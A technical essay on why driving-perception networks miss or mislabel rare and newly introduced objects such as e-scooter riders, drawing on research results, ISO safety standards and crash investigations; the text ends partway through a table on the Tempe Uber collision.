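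The evidence for this mechanism comes from experiments that removed the false background examples. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) pasted annotated objects onto a background made from one small patch of the same image, which leaves little room for unannotated objects. This improved detection of unfamiliar objects on several datasets. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) took background examples only from regions that almost certainly contain no object. This worked better than training without any background examples.

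*Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out that unknown objects may already be present in the training images without labels. A network may, for example, have been trained to ignore strollers in thousands of images. A network trained before e-scooters existed has not been trained to ignore them, so its output depends on what the e-scooter resembles. A new type that looks like a labelled class may therefore be easier to detect than an old type that engineers left out of the label set.

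### Why confidence can stay high

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks can become more confident as their input becomes less like the training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

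Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some point, αx stays in a single region, where the logit for class k is

f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

with v_k and a_k fixed. The gap between the highest logit and the others then grows in proportion to α, and the softmax function converts this growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. The e-scooter example shows how quickly this happens. Doubling all four logits would raise the probability of "pedestrian" from 78% to 95%, and tripling them would raise it to 99%.

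Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. They therefore also measured confidence on real images. One network was trained to sort small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, such as aeroplanes and cats. Its confidence should be 10% when it has no basis for choosing one class over another. Its average confidence was 95% on test images from CIFAR-10, 80% on photographs of house numbers, 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and 83% on random noise.

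Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence on noise, using the noise images on which it was most confident. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, but it stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is the most relevant to driving, because a new kind of vehicle has wheels, panels and perhaps a rider, so it looks much more like the training data than noise does. These were small classifiers from 2018, and their exact percentages are weak evidence about a modern detector.

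An e-scooter rider looks like a pedestrian, and the network has no class that fits the person and the scooter together. These facts explain the network's high confidence better than the rider's distance from the training data does.

### Absorbed, ignored or flickering

A network may assign an object outside its label set to the nearest known class, treat it as background, or switch between outputs from one image to the next.

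The nearest class depends on the cues the network has learned to use. Sanders and Karpinski (2021), in *Implications for Interactions Between Micromobility and Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that cues such as "is standing" and "is travelling on sidewalk" may lead a network to classify an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian. If the bounding box is accurate, the vehicle can still locate the rider, but the wrong class may cause it to predict the rider's movement incorrectly.

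Suppression is usually worse, because the network leaves the object out of the list it passes on, and software that relies only on that list has no sign that anything was there.

Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector may report an object only sporadically over a short video, or with widely varying confidence, even though the images hardly change. This flickering can affect familiar objects too, but it is probably more common with objects that fall between two classes. If the rider in the e-scooter example turns and the handlebar comes into view, the "pedestrian" logit might drop to 3.2 and the "cyclist" logit rise to 3.4, which would change the output to "cyclist" with 52% confidence.

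On the way there, both logits might pass through 3.3, giving each class a probability of 47%. If later software discards every detection below 50%, it will discard the rider in that image, even though "pedestrian" and "cyclist" have a combined probability of 95% and either label would mean that a person is there.

### E-scooters before they had a class

Shared e-scooters spread rapidly in 2018. Many detectors at the time had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs published in 2014, whose 80 classes include "person" and "bicycle" but not "e-scooter". In *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) ran YOLOv3, a widely used detector trained on COCO, and it labelled the riders it found as persons.

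The team kept the detector and added a second network to correct its labels. For each detected person, software widened the box to three times its width and extended it downwards by a quarter of its height to include any scooter. The second network classified the enlarged crop as a rider or a non-rider. To train it, the team drove a car with six cameras, recorded 83 encounters with e-scooter riders and added 229 images from the web. This produced about 18,900 crops, half of them showing riders.

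The second network correctly classified 91% of 2,497 crops from a separate day of recording. The complete system identified only 127 (74%) of the 171 riders in 276 whole images. It labelled 13 riders as pedestrians and missed the other 31.

The label set explains why YOLOv3 called every rider it found a person, but it probably does not explain why YOLOv3 missed the other 31 riders. YOLOv3 found a larger share of riders (140 of 171, or 82%) than of other people (622 of 985, or 63%). Apurv and colleagues report that many of the missed riders were far away, which would make them hard to detect whatever they were riding.

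Partly hidden riders are harder to classify because a parked car tends to hide the scooter, which is the main thing that distinguishes a rider from a pedestrian. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* with 543 images of riders and 587 of pedestrians and cyclists, who were between 0 and 99% hidden. In some images they had pasted the obstructing object in front of the person. The 2021 system had an accuracy of 44% on this collection.

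Their own system used a different person detector and a larger second network. If the box around a person was less than 2.5 times as tall as it was wide, the person was probably partly hidden, so the software extended the crop further down to look for a scooter. Accuracy rose to 60%. Replacing only the second network in the 2021 system had raised it to 46%, so most of the gain came from the new detector and the better crops. In general, accuracy still fell as more of the rider was hidden.

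Neither result is impressive, since a rule that called everyone a non-rider would be right for 52% of these images. The comparison is a little unfair, because the systems also had to find the people before classifying them. But the 91% accuracy from the earlier study clearly didn't carry over to crowded streets. Gilroy and colleagues point out that the earlier study's test data included very few partly hidden riders.

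### E-scooters with a class of their own

By March 2026, researchers could train a detector with dedicated e-scooter classes. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) provides 8,706 images recorded in Gothenburg between July 2024 and June 2025 from an e-scooter, from a bicycle and on foot. The 34,866 annotated objects comprise 17,032 pedestrians, 4,772 cyclists, 5,091 e-scooterists, 4,289 bicycles without riders and 3,682 e-scooters without riders. Each e-scooterist box contains both the rider and the scooter, so a detector can learn the combination without a second network to check for a scooter.

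Rasch and Pai trained three detectors and tested them on scenes kept out of training. The table shows the AP of RF-DETR, the best of the three.

| Class | Small | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooterist | 49.9 | 81.6 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
| Cyclist | 33.2 | 72.5 | 93.2 | 81.3 |
| E-scooter without rider | 22.6 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 70.2 |
| Pedestrian | 43.8 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 62.9 |
| Bicycle without rider | 23.3 | 41.1 | 81.8 | 59.7 |

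COCO has no class for e-scooterists, and detectors had routinely mislabelled them, but detectors trained on about 5,000 labelled examples detected them better than any of the other four classes in the test. Many of the pedestrians in the dataset are small background figures, which lowers the pedestrian class's overall score, but e-scooterists also scored higher than pedestrians within each size group. Human annotators also agreed with one another most often on e-scooterists, so the class may be distinctive once defined.

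All the images behind this result come from one city. Most were taken in daylight and good weather, whereas *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a finding that around 40% of e-scooter injuries happened at night. The camera was at the height of a handlebar or a walker's hand, often on cycle paths and pavements, so a detector for cars would need to be tested separately. Fallen and folded scooters remained difficult to detect because the dataset contains few of them.

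Rasch and Pai's new label set also leaves out monowheels and low-speed mopeds, which were less common in Sweden. If either becomes popular, a detector trained on *MicroVision* will have the same problem with it that COCO detectors had with e-scooters. Other datasets have been slow to add e-scooters. Eight years after shared e-scooters became popular, *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* still says that only a limited number of recent traffic datasets include them.

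### What CODA measured

E-scooters are a single type of object, and they resemble pedestrians. CODA covers many more types and reports results separately for unusual instances of common classes and for instances of novel classes. Li and colleagues assembled its 1,500 scenes from three existing datasets: 309 from KITTI (recorded in Germany), 134 from nuScenes and 1,057 from ONCE. Six of its 34 classes count as common: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle. The other classes, including dogs, strollers, cones and barriers, make up more than 90% of its 5,937 objects.

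ONCE was too large to check by hand, so the team first filtered it with software. The software removed ground points from the lidar data, grouped the rest into clusters and drew a box around each cluster in the camera image. It then discarded boxes that mostly covered buildings, vegetation or other background, along with objects that an existing detector had recognised as common. This left about a tenth of the scenes, which people then checked.

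They then ran standard detectors on CODA and measured average recall, the share of annotated objects for which a detector returns an accurate enough box, averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95%. Precision would have been misleading because CODA has annotations only for the unusual objects, so correctly detecting an ordinary car would count as a false alarm. The table gives average recall, in per cent, for six detectors trained on BDD100K, an American driving dataset.

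| Detector | Own dataset | Common classes in CODA | Novel classes in CODA | All CODA objects, ignoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 40.4 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 24.4 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 41.4 | 25.7 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Deformable DETR | 42.3 | 28.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.2 | 27.4 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN with a Swin image network | 43.5 | 31.0 | 6.5 | 9.9 |

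The detectors' recall was 40% to 44% on their own data, 24% to 31% on unusual instances of common classes, and less than 10% on novel classes. RetinaNet had a small lead on novel classes because it returned more boxes, and it did no better than Faster R-CNN when limited to ten boxes per image. Cascade R-CNN with Swin had the best recall on its own dataset and on common classes, but the worst on novel classes.

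A detection of a novel object counted if it had any label outside the common classes, even a wrong one, such as BDD100K's "traffic sign" or "motorcycle". A dog labelled "pedestrian" did not count, so some of the low scores could be due to detectors giving novel objects common labels. The last column tests this explanation, because any box in the right place counts there, whatever its label. Recall was still only 9% to 13%, and even with the most lenient overlap requirement, 50%, it was between 17% and 23%. The detectors had therefore missed most of the objects or drawn very inaccurate boxes around them, rather than assigning them to another class.

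The sensors had often registered the objects anyway. Li and colleagues tested their lidar-based search on the large objects in the KITTI part. They had selected these objects without using the search. It found 44.9% of them with at least 50% overlap, while a Faster R-CNN detector found 8.3%.

The gap in recall between common and novel classes is partly due to object size. The common objects in CODA are mostly large in the image, while many of the novel ones are small. Among large objects only, the BDD100K detectors had a recall of 26% to 36% on common classes and 11% to 16% on novel classes. Recall was therefore two to three times as high on common classes, compared with roughly three to five times for objects of all sizes. Novelty still matters among large objects, but less than it appears to when all sizes are counted together.

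The change of country and camera may also contribute to the drop from the detectors' own data, since none of the CODA scenes come from the United States. The selection method may contribute too, because it discarded common objects that an existing detector could recognise. But all six detectors scored slightly higher on common classes in the ONCE part, where the team used this method, than in CODA as a whole, so the selection is unlikely to explain much of the drop on those classes.

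ORE, the open-world detector from *Towards Open World Object Detection*, can label objects "unknown", but its recall on novel classes was 3.4%, even though Li and colleagues had used CODA images to adjust the part that separates known objects from unknown ones. ORE was trained on a different dataset from the detectors in the table, so its score isn't directly comparable with theirs.

CODA's main limitation is that most of its novel classes, such as cones and dogs, are old types of object that label sets leave out. The experiment therefore cannot measure how well a detector finds a vehicle introduced after the detector's development cut-off. Recall on such a vehicle could be higher or lower. Cones probably appeared unannotated in the BDD100K images, which would have taught the detectors to ignore them. The detectors would not have learned to ignore a new vehicle, but they would also have learned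 nothing about its appearance.

### Later results with foundation models

Foundation models, which learn from very large and varied collections of images and text, have since raised scores on CODA considerably. Most of this later work uses an extended version of CODA, which *OpenNet* (2023) describes as having 9,768 images and 29 classes, 23 of them novel.

The largest reported gain in finding objects comes from Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They trained a model on about 1.3 million image-text pairs. They then converted driving images into maps of depth and surface direction, in which an unfamiliar object stands out by its shape, whatever its colour or texture. The model, prompted to find "all objects", drew boxes on these maps, and a second detector learned from the boxes and from ordinary annotated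 images. The second detector's average recall on the unusual objects in CODA was 76.6%, compared with 5.3% for ORE.

This comparison overstates the new system's advantage. Its training data included 100 annotated images from CODA, with all the novel classes merged into one, so it had learned to report objects such as cones and barriers. The second detector had also started from a network trained on some 1.7 million annotated images of everyday objects. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. The result is good evidence that engineers can close a gap in the label set with little effort when examples of the missing types already exist, but much weaker evidence about a type that nobody has photographed.

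In *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether vision-language models can name the objects. They marked an object with a red rectangle and asked each model to describe it and explain how it affected the driving. A language model scored each answer against a reference answer, and the researchers rescaled the scores to a maximum of 100. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, scored 56.3 and Google's Gemini-Pro scored 51.4. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on similar scenes scored 77.7. GPT-4V's score may be somewhat too high, because it had drafted the reference answers, which people then corrected.

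*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on this benchmark. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, scored 67.9 and 65.4 without any training on CODA. Qwen did best on cones (84.9) and much worse on pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users (54.6). Adding a small module that had learned the appearance and names of the rare classes raised the overall scores to 75.4 and 74.2. An older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 42.1 in the first paper and 46.5 in this one, so scores from the two papers are only roughly comparable. Qwen and InternVL3 are both small models from 2025, and the largest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

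The rectangle makes this task easier than the one in a vehicle because the model doesn't have to find the object, which is what the standard detectors on CODA mainly failed to do. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V describe whole scenes, it tended to focus on prominent objects and overlook less conspicuous obstacles.

A model with a large vocabulary can still mislabel a rare object as a common one. In an example from Hu and colleagues, LLaVA called a clearly visible bollard a traffic light, although "bollard" is in its vocabulary. When the researchers listed all the class names in the prompt as possible answers, the same model's score rose slightly overall but fell from 48.8 to 33.1 on traffic signs.

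Vision-language detectors that search for objects named in a prompt also have a label set, although an engineer can change it by editing the prompt. An object missing from the list can still receive the wrong name, as it can in an ordinary detector. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tests for this by removing from the list every class present in the image, so that any detection must be an error. Somebody has to know that a new type exists before adding its name, and the name helps only if the model's training data included the type. A foundation model may have a more recent development cut-off and far broader data, but a vehicle introduced after the cut-off is still new to it.

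## How a perception error becomes a vehicle hazard

A missing box or a wrong label can cause harm only through its effect on the software that turns the network's list of objects into predictions, a planned path, and commands to the brakes and steering. Each of these steps can correct an error or make it worse. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise even though no component has broken down, provides the usual vocabulary for tracing an error through these steps.

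### From weakness to hazardous behaviour

ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what engineers asked the system to do, for example when the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign.

A specific condition in the driving scene, called a triggering condition, activates the weakness. The affected element then produces a wrong or missing output, known as an output insufficiency. This output, alone or together with the errors of other elements, contributes to hazardous vehicle behaviour. Harm follows only if there is someone or something to hit and nobody regains control in time.

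The table traces this chain for a rare input and for a new object type.

| Step | Overturned truck | E-scooter rider, for a network that predates e-scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Poor detection of trucks on their sides, because the training data contain hardly any | No class for a rider on a scooter, and no examples of one |
| Triggering condition | A truck lies across the lane | A rider approaches the lane from the side |
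| Output insufficiency | No box, or a score so low that later software discards it | A box labelled "pedestrian" |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps its speed towards the truck | The car keeps its speed because it expects the rider to arrive much later |

The system's weakness with the truck is in its performance, since the specification already includes trucks. Its weakness with the rider is mainly in the specification. The type of weakness depends on whether the label set includes the object, not on how new the object is. A sofa is a familiar object with no label, so it would also reveal a gap in the specification.

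When engineers can write down the chain from perception error to hazard depends partly on when the object first appeared. ISO uses the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition that engineers suspect, but have not yet shown, to cause trouble. Before release, a team could list an overturned truck as one of these conditions, lay a truck on its side on a test track and see what the car does. But a team working in 2015 would have had little reason to list shared e-scooters.

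It is debatable whether the 2015 network had a functional insufficiency. By definition, an insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it, and there were hardly any e-scooters in 2015 to act as that condition. The specification was adequate for the streets of 2015 and became inadequate as e-scooters became common, although the software had not changed.

The standard also distinguishes weaknesses that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only when combined with other weaknesses. If a car relies on one camera network, missing the truck is enough to cause hazardous behaviour. If the car also has a lidar system that would stop it, both have to fail. But a second network adds less protection than it seems to if engineers trained it with the same label set, because neither network then has a class for the e-scooter rider.

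### Missed objects, needless braking and harmless errors

Missing an object in a single image is rarely dangerous. A car moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 2.5 m between images if its camera takes twelve a second. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 75 m to stop, so the danger comes from missing the object in image after image until it is less than 75 m away.

Unfamiliar objects make such runs of misses more likely, because a network may detect them only intermittently. Suppose that later software accepts an object only after three detections in a row, to filter out false alarms. If the network detects a familiar object in 90% of images, independently from one image to the next, the software accepts it after 3.7 images on average, or about 9 m of travel at 30 m/s. If the network detects an unfamiliar object in only 50% of images, the software accepts it after 14 images on average, or 35 m.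 The delay could be longer in practice, because the object looks much the same in successive images and the misses are therefore probably not independent.

The opposite error is braking for something that poses no danger. ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign beside a motorway for a vehicle ahead. The main danger is to the traffic behind. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the first brakes to a standstill, a driver behind who brakes equally hard but 1.5 seconds later needs a gap of at least 45 m to avoid a collision. A driver following one second behind has only 30 m. A new kind of object could cause the same error, for instance if a network labels a delivery robot waiting at the kerb as a pedestrian about to cross.

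Engineers can usually reduce misses by accepting detections with lower scores, but this causes more needless braking. The right balance depends on speed and traffic, and a score threshold chosen for familiar objects may work poorly for unfamiliar ones.

Many errors have no effect on the vehicle's safety. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that meets an unfamiliar road sign requiring drivers to stop. The car may drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but it behaves correctly if the network mistakes the sign for another that also means stop. Even then, a slightly different view of the sign might lead to a wrong label that lets the car continue. Abrecht and colleagues therefore treat unseen inputs as making hazardous behaviour more likely, but not certain in any one case.

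Distance can make an error harmless too. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car driving at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 m away. The car would need a minute to reach the pedestrian, and a camera taking twelve images a second would give the network 720 more chances to detect the person in that time. Common accuracy measures nevertheless count this miss the same as missing someone directly in front of the car.

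A car can also locate an object correctly and still plan badly because it predicts the wrong movement, for example when it labels an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian.

### A rider predicted to walk

In Germany, e-scooters may travel at up to 20 km/h and must use the cycle lane or, where there is none, the road, but many riders use the footpath. Zhang, Leschik and colleagues, in *E-scooters and bicycles*, filmed traffic at three places in Berlin from a 12-metre mast. On a straight road, 16% of e-scooter riders used footpaths or pedestrian crossings, compared with 10% of cyclists. The shares were 51% and 21% at an intersection, and 68% and 46% in a shared space. E-scooter riders are therefore often in places that a network associates with pedestrians.

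Suppose a rider on a footpath is heading straight towards a road at 20 km/h (5.56 m/s), 14 m from the edge of a lane 3 m wide. A car in that lane is driving at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and is 36 m, or 3 seconds, from the point where their paths cross. The network labels the rider "pedestrian", and the prediction software assumes a walking speed of 1.4 m/s.

| | Predicted, as a pedestrian | Actual rider |
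|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.4 m/s | 5.56 m/s |
| Distance covered in 3 s | 4.2 m | 16.7 m |
| Time needed to reach the lane | 10 s | 2.5 s |
| Position when the car arrives | 9.8 m short of the lane | 2.7 m into the lane |

The prediction leaves a comfortable margin, so the car keeps its speed. In fact, the front of the scooter is 2.7 m into the lane when the car arrives. If the scooter is 1.2 m long and the car is 1.8 m wide and centered in the lane, the car hits the back half of the scooter.

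Updating the rider's position in every image does not prevent this if the software still predicts the rider's motion at walking speed. With braking at 6 m/s² and half a second to react, the car needs 18 m to stop, so the decision to brake has to come within the first 1.5 seconds. At that point the rider is 5.7 m from the lane. Covering that distance at 1.4 m/s would take another 4 seconds, and the car will pass in 1.5, so the software predicts no collision. It first predicts one 2.4 seconds after the start, when the car is less than 8 m from the crossing point and can no longer stop in time.

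### What tracking corrects

The example assumes that the software infers an object's speed from its class, but most driving systems measure speed. A tracker links detections of the same object across successive images and calculates how fast it is moving. Zhang and colleagues did this in their own analysis with a form of Kalman filter, which predicts each new position from the previous motion and then corrects the prediction with the next measurement. However, they took each object's size from a table of average values for its class. A system like this would give a mislabeled e-scooter rider the wrong size but approximately the right speed.

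If the car has measured the rider's speed as 5.56 m/s, the simplest prediction is that the rider will keep the same speed and direction and be in the lane after 3 seconds, so the car brakes. A rider who has been in plain view for a second or more is therefore fairly safe from this error.

The class matters more when the rider has just come out from behind a parked van. Suppose each measured position is off by 0.3 m at random and the camera takes twelve images a second. A speed calculated from the first two images then has a typical error of 5.1 m/s, almost as large as the rider's speed. After seven images, the error falls to about 0.7 m/s, but these take half a second, in which the car travels 6 m. Until then, the software has to rely partly on an initial guess, most obviously one based on the class, and that guess will be too low if the class is "pedestrian".

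Radar shortens this delay because it measures speed directly, but only the speed towards or away from the sensor. At the start of the worked example, that component is about 2.2 m/s of the rider's 5.56 m/s, once the system has subtracted the car's own motion. This is still faster than a person walking at 1.4 m/s could move in any direction, so a system that compared the measured speed with walking speed could detect that the label does not match the motion.

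An object's class also matters when its motion is about to change. A rider going along the footpath parallel to the road has no measured speed towards the lane. A rider who is 2 m from the lane and turns sharply into it without slowing down reaches it in about 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a walker. A tracker can detect the turn only after it has begun, but if the object has been classified as a rider, the planner can leave more room or slow down beforehand.

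Braking differs between vehicles as well. Dozza, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How do different micro-mobility vehicles affect longitudinal control?*, recruited 34 people to ride an e-scooter, a bicycle and a Segway on a test site. In one task, participants rode at 17 to 20 km/h, then tried to brake as late and as hard as possible without crossing a line. They crossed it in 61% of trials on the e-scooter, compared with 14% on the bicycle and 18% on the same bicycle with electric assistance. They also took longer to start braking on the e-scooter when an experimenter unexpectedly told them to stop.

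The participants had much more experience with bicycles, so the experiment probably overstates the difference for practised e-scooter riders. But it suggests that relabelling riders as cyclists, the next closest class in many label sets, would still cause an error, because the car would overestimate how reliably they would stop at the kerb. Dozza and colleagues modelled each vehicle's acceleration and braking separately so that emergency braking systems could predict riders' movements better, but a system has to identify the vehicle correctly to use the right model.

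### Detecting that something is there

To avoid hitting an object, a car must detect that something solid is in its path, but it does not have to classify the object correctly. Class-agnostic detection is the task of finding that something occupies space without identifying what it is.

The basic lidar method is geometric. Software estimates the road surface, removes the points on it and groups the remaining points into clusters. A cluster in the lane is an obstacle, whether it is an overturned truck or a type of vehicle first built after the software was written. Li and colleagues used this method in the lidar search that assembled CODA, which allowed them to find large objects that a standard camera detector missed.

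Many systems store the result in an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into cells and records the odds that each cell contains something. The system updates these odds without using a label set. Each laser return from a cell multiplies its odds by some factor, and each beam that passes through the cell reduces them. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and each return multiplies them by 4, three returns raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%.

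An occupancy network is a neural network that estimates which cells are occupied, often from camera images alone. Developers can take its training targets from lidar recordings, in which a surface counts as occupied whatever kind of object it belongs to. This avoids one cause of missed objects in ordinary detectors, which learn to treat anything unannotated as background. But an occupancy network still learns from recordings made before its development cut-off, so it may misjudge the shape of something very unfamiliar, whereas a laser return does not depend on training.

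Radar can also detect an object without classifying it, and it works in fog and darkness. But its returns are too sparse to show an object's outline well, and metal such as a drain cover or an overhead sign can look like an obstacle. Some driver-assistance systems therefore give little weight to radar returns from stationary objects. This prevents many false alarms but could also cause the system to miss a stopped truck.

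Lidar can also miss objects that lie between its beams. Beams 1 degree apart vertically are almost 0.9 m apart at a distance of 50 m, so one can hit the road in front of a tyre lying flat while the next passes over the tyre. Lidar also detects things that a car could safely drive through, such as a plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust on a cold day. If the software has not classified these things, it cannot easily distinguish them from solid obstacles, so a car that brakes for every occupied cell will sometimes brake needlessly.

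Class-agnostic methods can also measure motion, by tracking a cluster or estimating a speed for each occupied cell. This would be enough in the worked example, because the rider keeps a constant speed. Measuring motion would not help when the prediction depends on what the object is. A child crouching on the pavement and a rubbish bag may fill about the same cells and both have a measured speed of zero, but only the child might run into the road. A car could slow down for every unidentified object near its lane, but it would then drive very slowly in a city, where such objects are common.

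### How engineers rate the risk

The most familiar method for rating hazards in cars comes from the older standard ISO 26262. It uses three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

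Together, the three scores give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Higher levels have stricter requirements for development and testing. Combinations below A are rated QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough. If neither severity nor controllability is 0, the published table is equivalent to adding the three scores, with a sum of 7 giving ASIL A, 8 giving B, 9 giving C and 10 giving D. For the highest severity, S3, the levels are as follows.

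| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

A driverless car that fails to react to an e-scooter rider would probably be rated S3 and C3, since the rider could die and nobody in the car is ready to brake. In the standard's guidance, E1 is a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, and E4 is one that occurs on almost every drive. In a city where e-scooters go from rare to common, the rating could therefore rise from ASIL A to ASIL D even if the software does not change.

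Whether the rating would rise in practice depends on how engineers divide driving into situations. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, shows the procedure in a study of automated lane centring. Analysts list the situations a vehicle can be in, rate each for exposure, severity and controllability, look up its ASIL and assign the highest ASIL to the hazard. The study used 48 situations, defined by speed, road type, whether the driver is manoeuvring and whether pedestrians are present. E-scooters are not among these variables, so their spread would not change any exposure score. The final rating would also stay the same if another situation, such as pedestrians in city traffic, had already led to ASIL D.

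Finer divisions would show the change, but if analysts treated every unusual object as a separate situation, each situation would have very low exposure even if unusual objects were common overall. A driver who met each of a thousand object types once every ten years would have, on average, a hundred encounters a year.

Another difficulty is that ISO 26262 places the rating in the concept phase, at the start of development. At that point, engineers can estimate the exposure to overturned trucks from accident records, but they have no comparable records for a kind of vehicle that has yet to appear. Once it appears, the rating is out of date until somebody repeats the analysis.

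### Rating a network's failure to generalise

Pavlitska and colleagues applied this method to the weaknesses of perception networks, using the example of a camera-based system in a car that drives itself while a person remains available to take over. One weakness is lack of generalisation, which in their scheme includes both rare and new objects. The hazard is a collision after the network fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions, and the severity is fatal injury. Their safety goal is reliable detection and classification of objects in varied and previously unseen driving scenarios. This is hard to demonstrate because nobody can test a system against every unseen scenario.

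They combined this with a security analysis of what an attacker could do, following a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. In one of their scenarios, an attacker puts a previously unseen object in front of a vehicle to cause a crash. They rated the impact as high, the feasibility as medium and the risk as high. They gave the same ratings to a shift in the data that makes detection fail, but rated attacks that exploit a network's slowness as medium or low risk.

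Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility as only medium because such inputs are rare. This is convincing for objects that turn up by chance but less so for an attack, since an attacker can carry a sofa onto the road without knowing anything about neural networks. However, a large object in the road also endangers human drivers, so the attack exploits a weakness specific to the network only if a person would have noticed the object in time. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and are not based on incident data or a panel of experts.

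A more basic objection is that ISO 26262 was not meant for this kind of failure. The hazard analysis part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers only malfunctioning behaviour and explicitly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A network that labels an e-scooter rider "pedestrian" is working as its engineers built it. For this reason, Willers and colleagues assign missed detections to ISO 21448, and NHTSA left perception failures out of its lane-centring study.

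The boundary between the two standards is less sharp than this suggests. ISO 21448 acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 covers, but treats them separately because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and aims to prevent deviations from it, for example through backup hardware and careful software development. Even following these measures at ASIL D, the strictest level, would not train a network to recognize e-scooters.

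The objection is therefore stronger against using an ASIL to choose remedies for poor generalisation than against using severity, exposure and controllability to decide which weaknesses to address first. Pavlitska and colleagues mainly do the latter.

Relying on the ASIL alone could also mean overlooking a hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed the hazard of a hands-off driving function switching on by mistake in unsuitable conditions. The ISO 26262 analysis rated it QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. The same hazard needed further assessment under ISO 21448, whose initial evaluation considers severity and controllability but not exposure. A rare object therefore cannot be excluded at this stage because of its low exposure. With S3, C2 and E1, a failure to detect an overturned truck would be QM under ISO 26262 but would still need assessment under ISO 21448.

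A manufacturer considers frequency later, when it has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 gives the example of a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. Other criteria require the automated system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or its benefits to outweigh any new risks. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) describes a method for dividing an overall limit into numerical targets for individual networks.

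For one type of object, the expected number of accidents per kilometre equals the number of encounters per kilometre multiplied by the probability that an encounter ends in an accident. Suppose a car meets an e-scooter rider once every 100,000 km, and one encounter in 100,000 ends in an accident. This gives one accident every 10 billion km, which might be well within the limit. If e-scooters spread until the car meets one every 10 km, the same software causes one accident every million km. To return to the original rate, engineers would have to make an accident 10,000 times less likely in each encounter.

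## Road incidents involving rare and new objects

Investigators and manufacturers have described a few collisions in enough detail to show which part of the driving software failed. Most involve familiar objects in unusual situations, and in several the software detected the object but predicted its movement wrongly. Collisions with new kinds of object are harder to find, partly because of how companies and regulators record crashes.

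### A person pushing a bicycle in Tempe

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

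Uber's system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicyclist, or as "other" if it was unknown. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows how the system then classified her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
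| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
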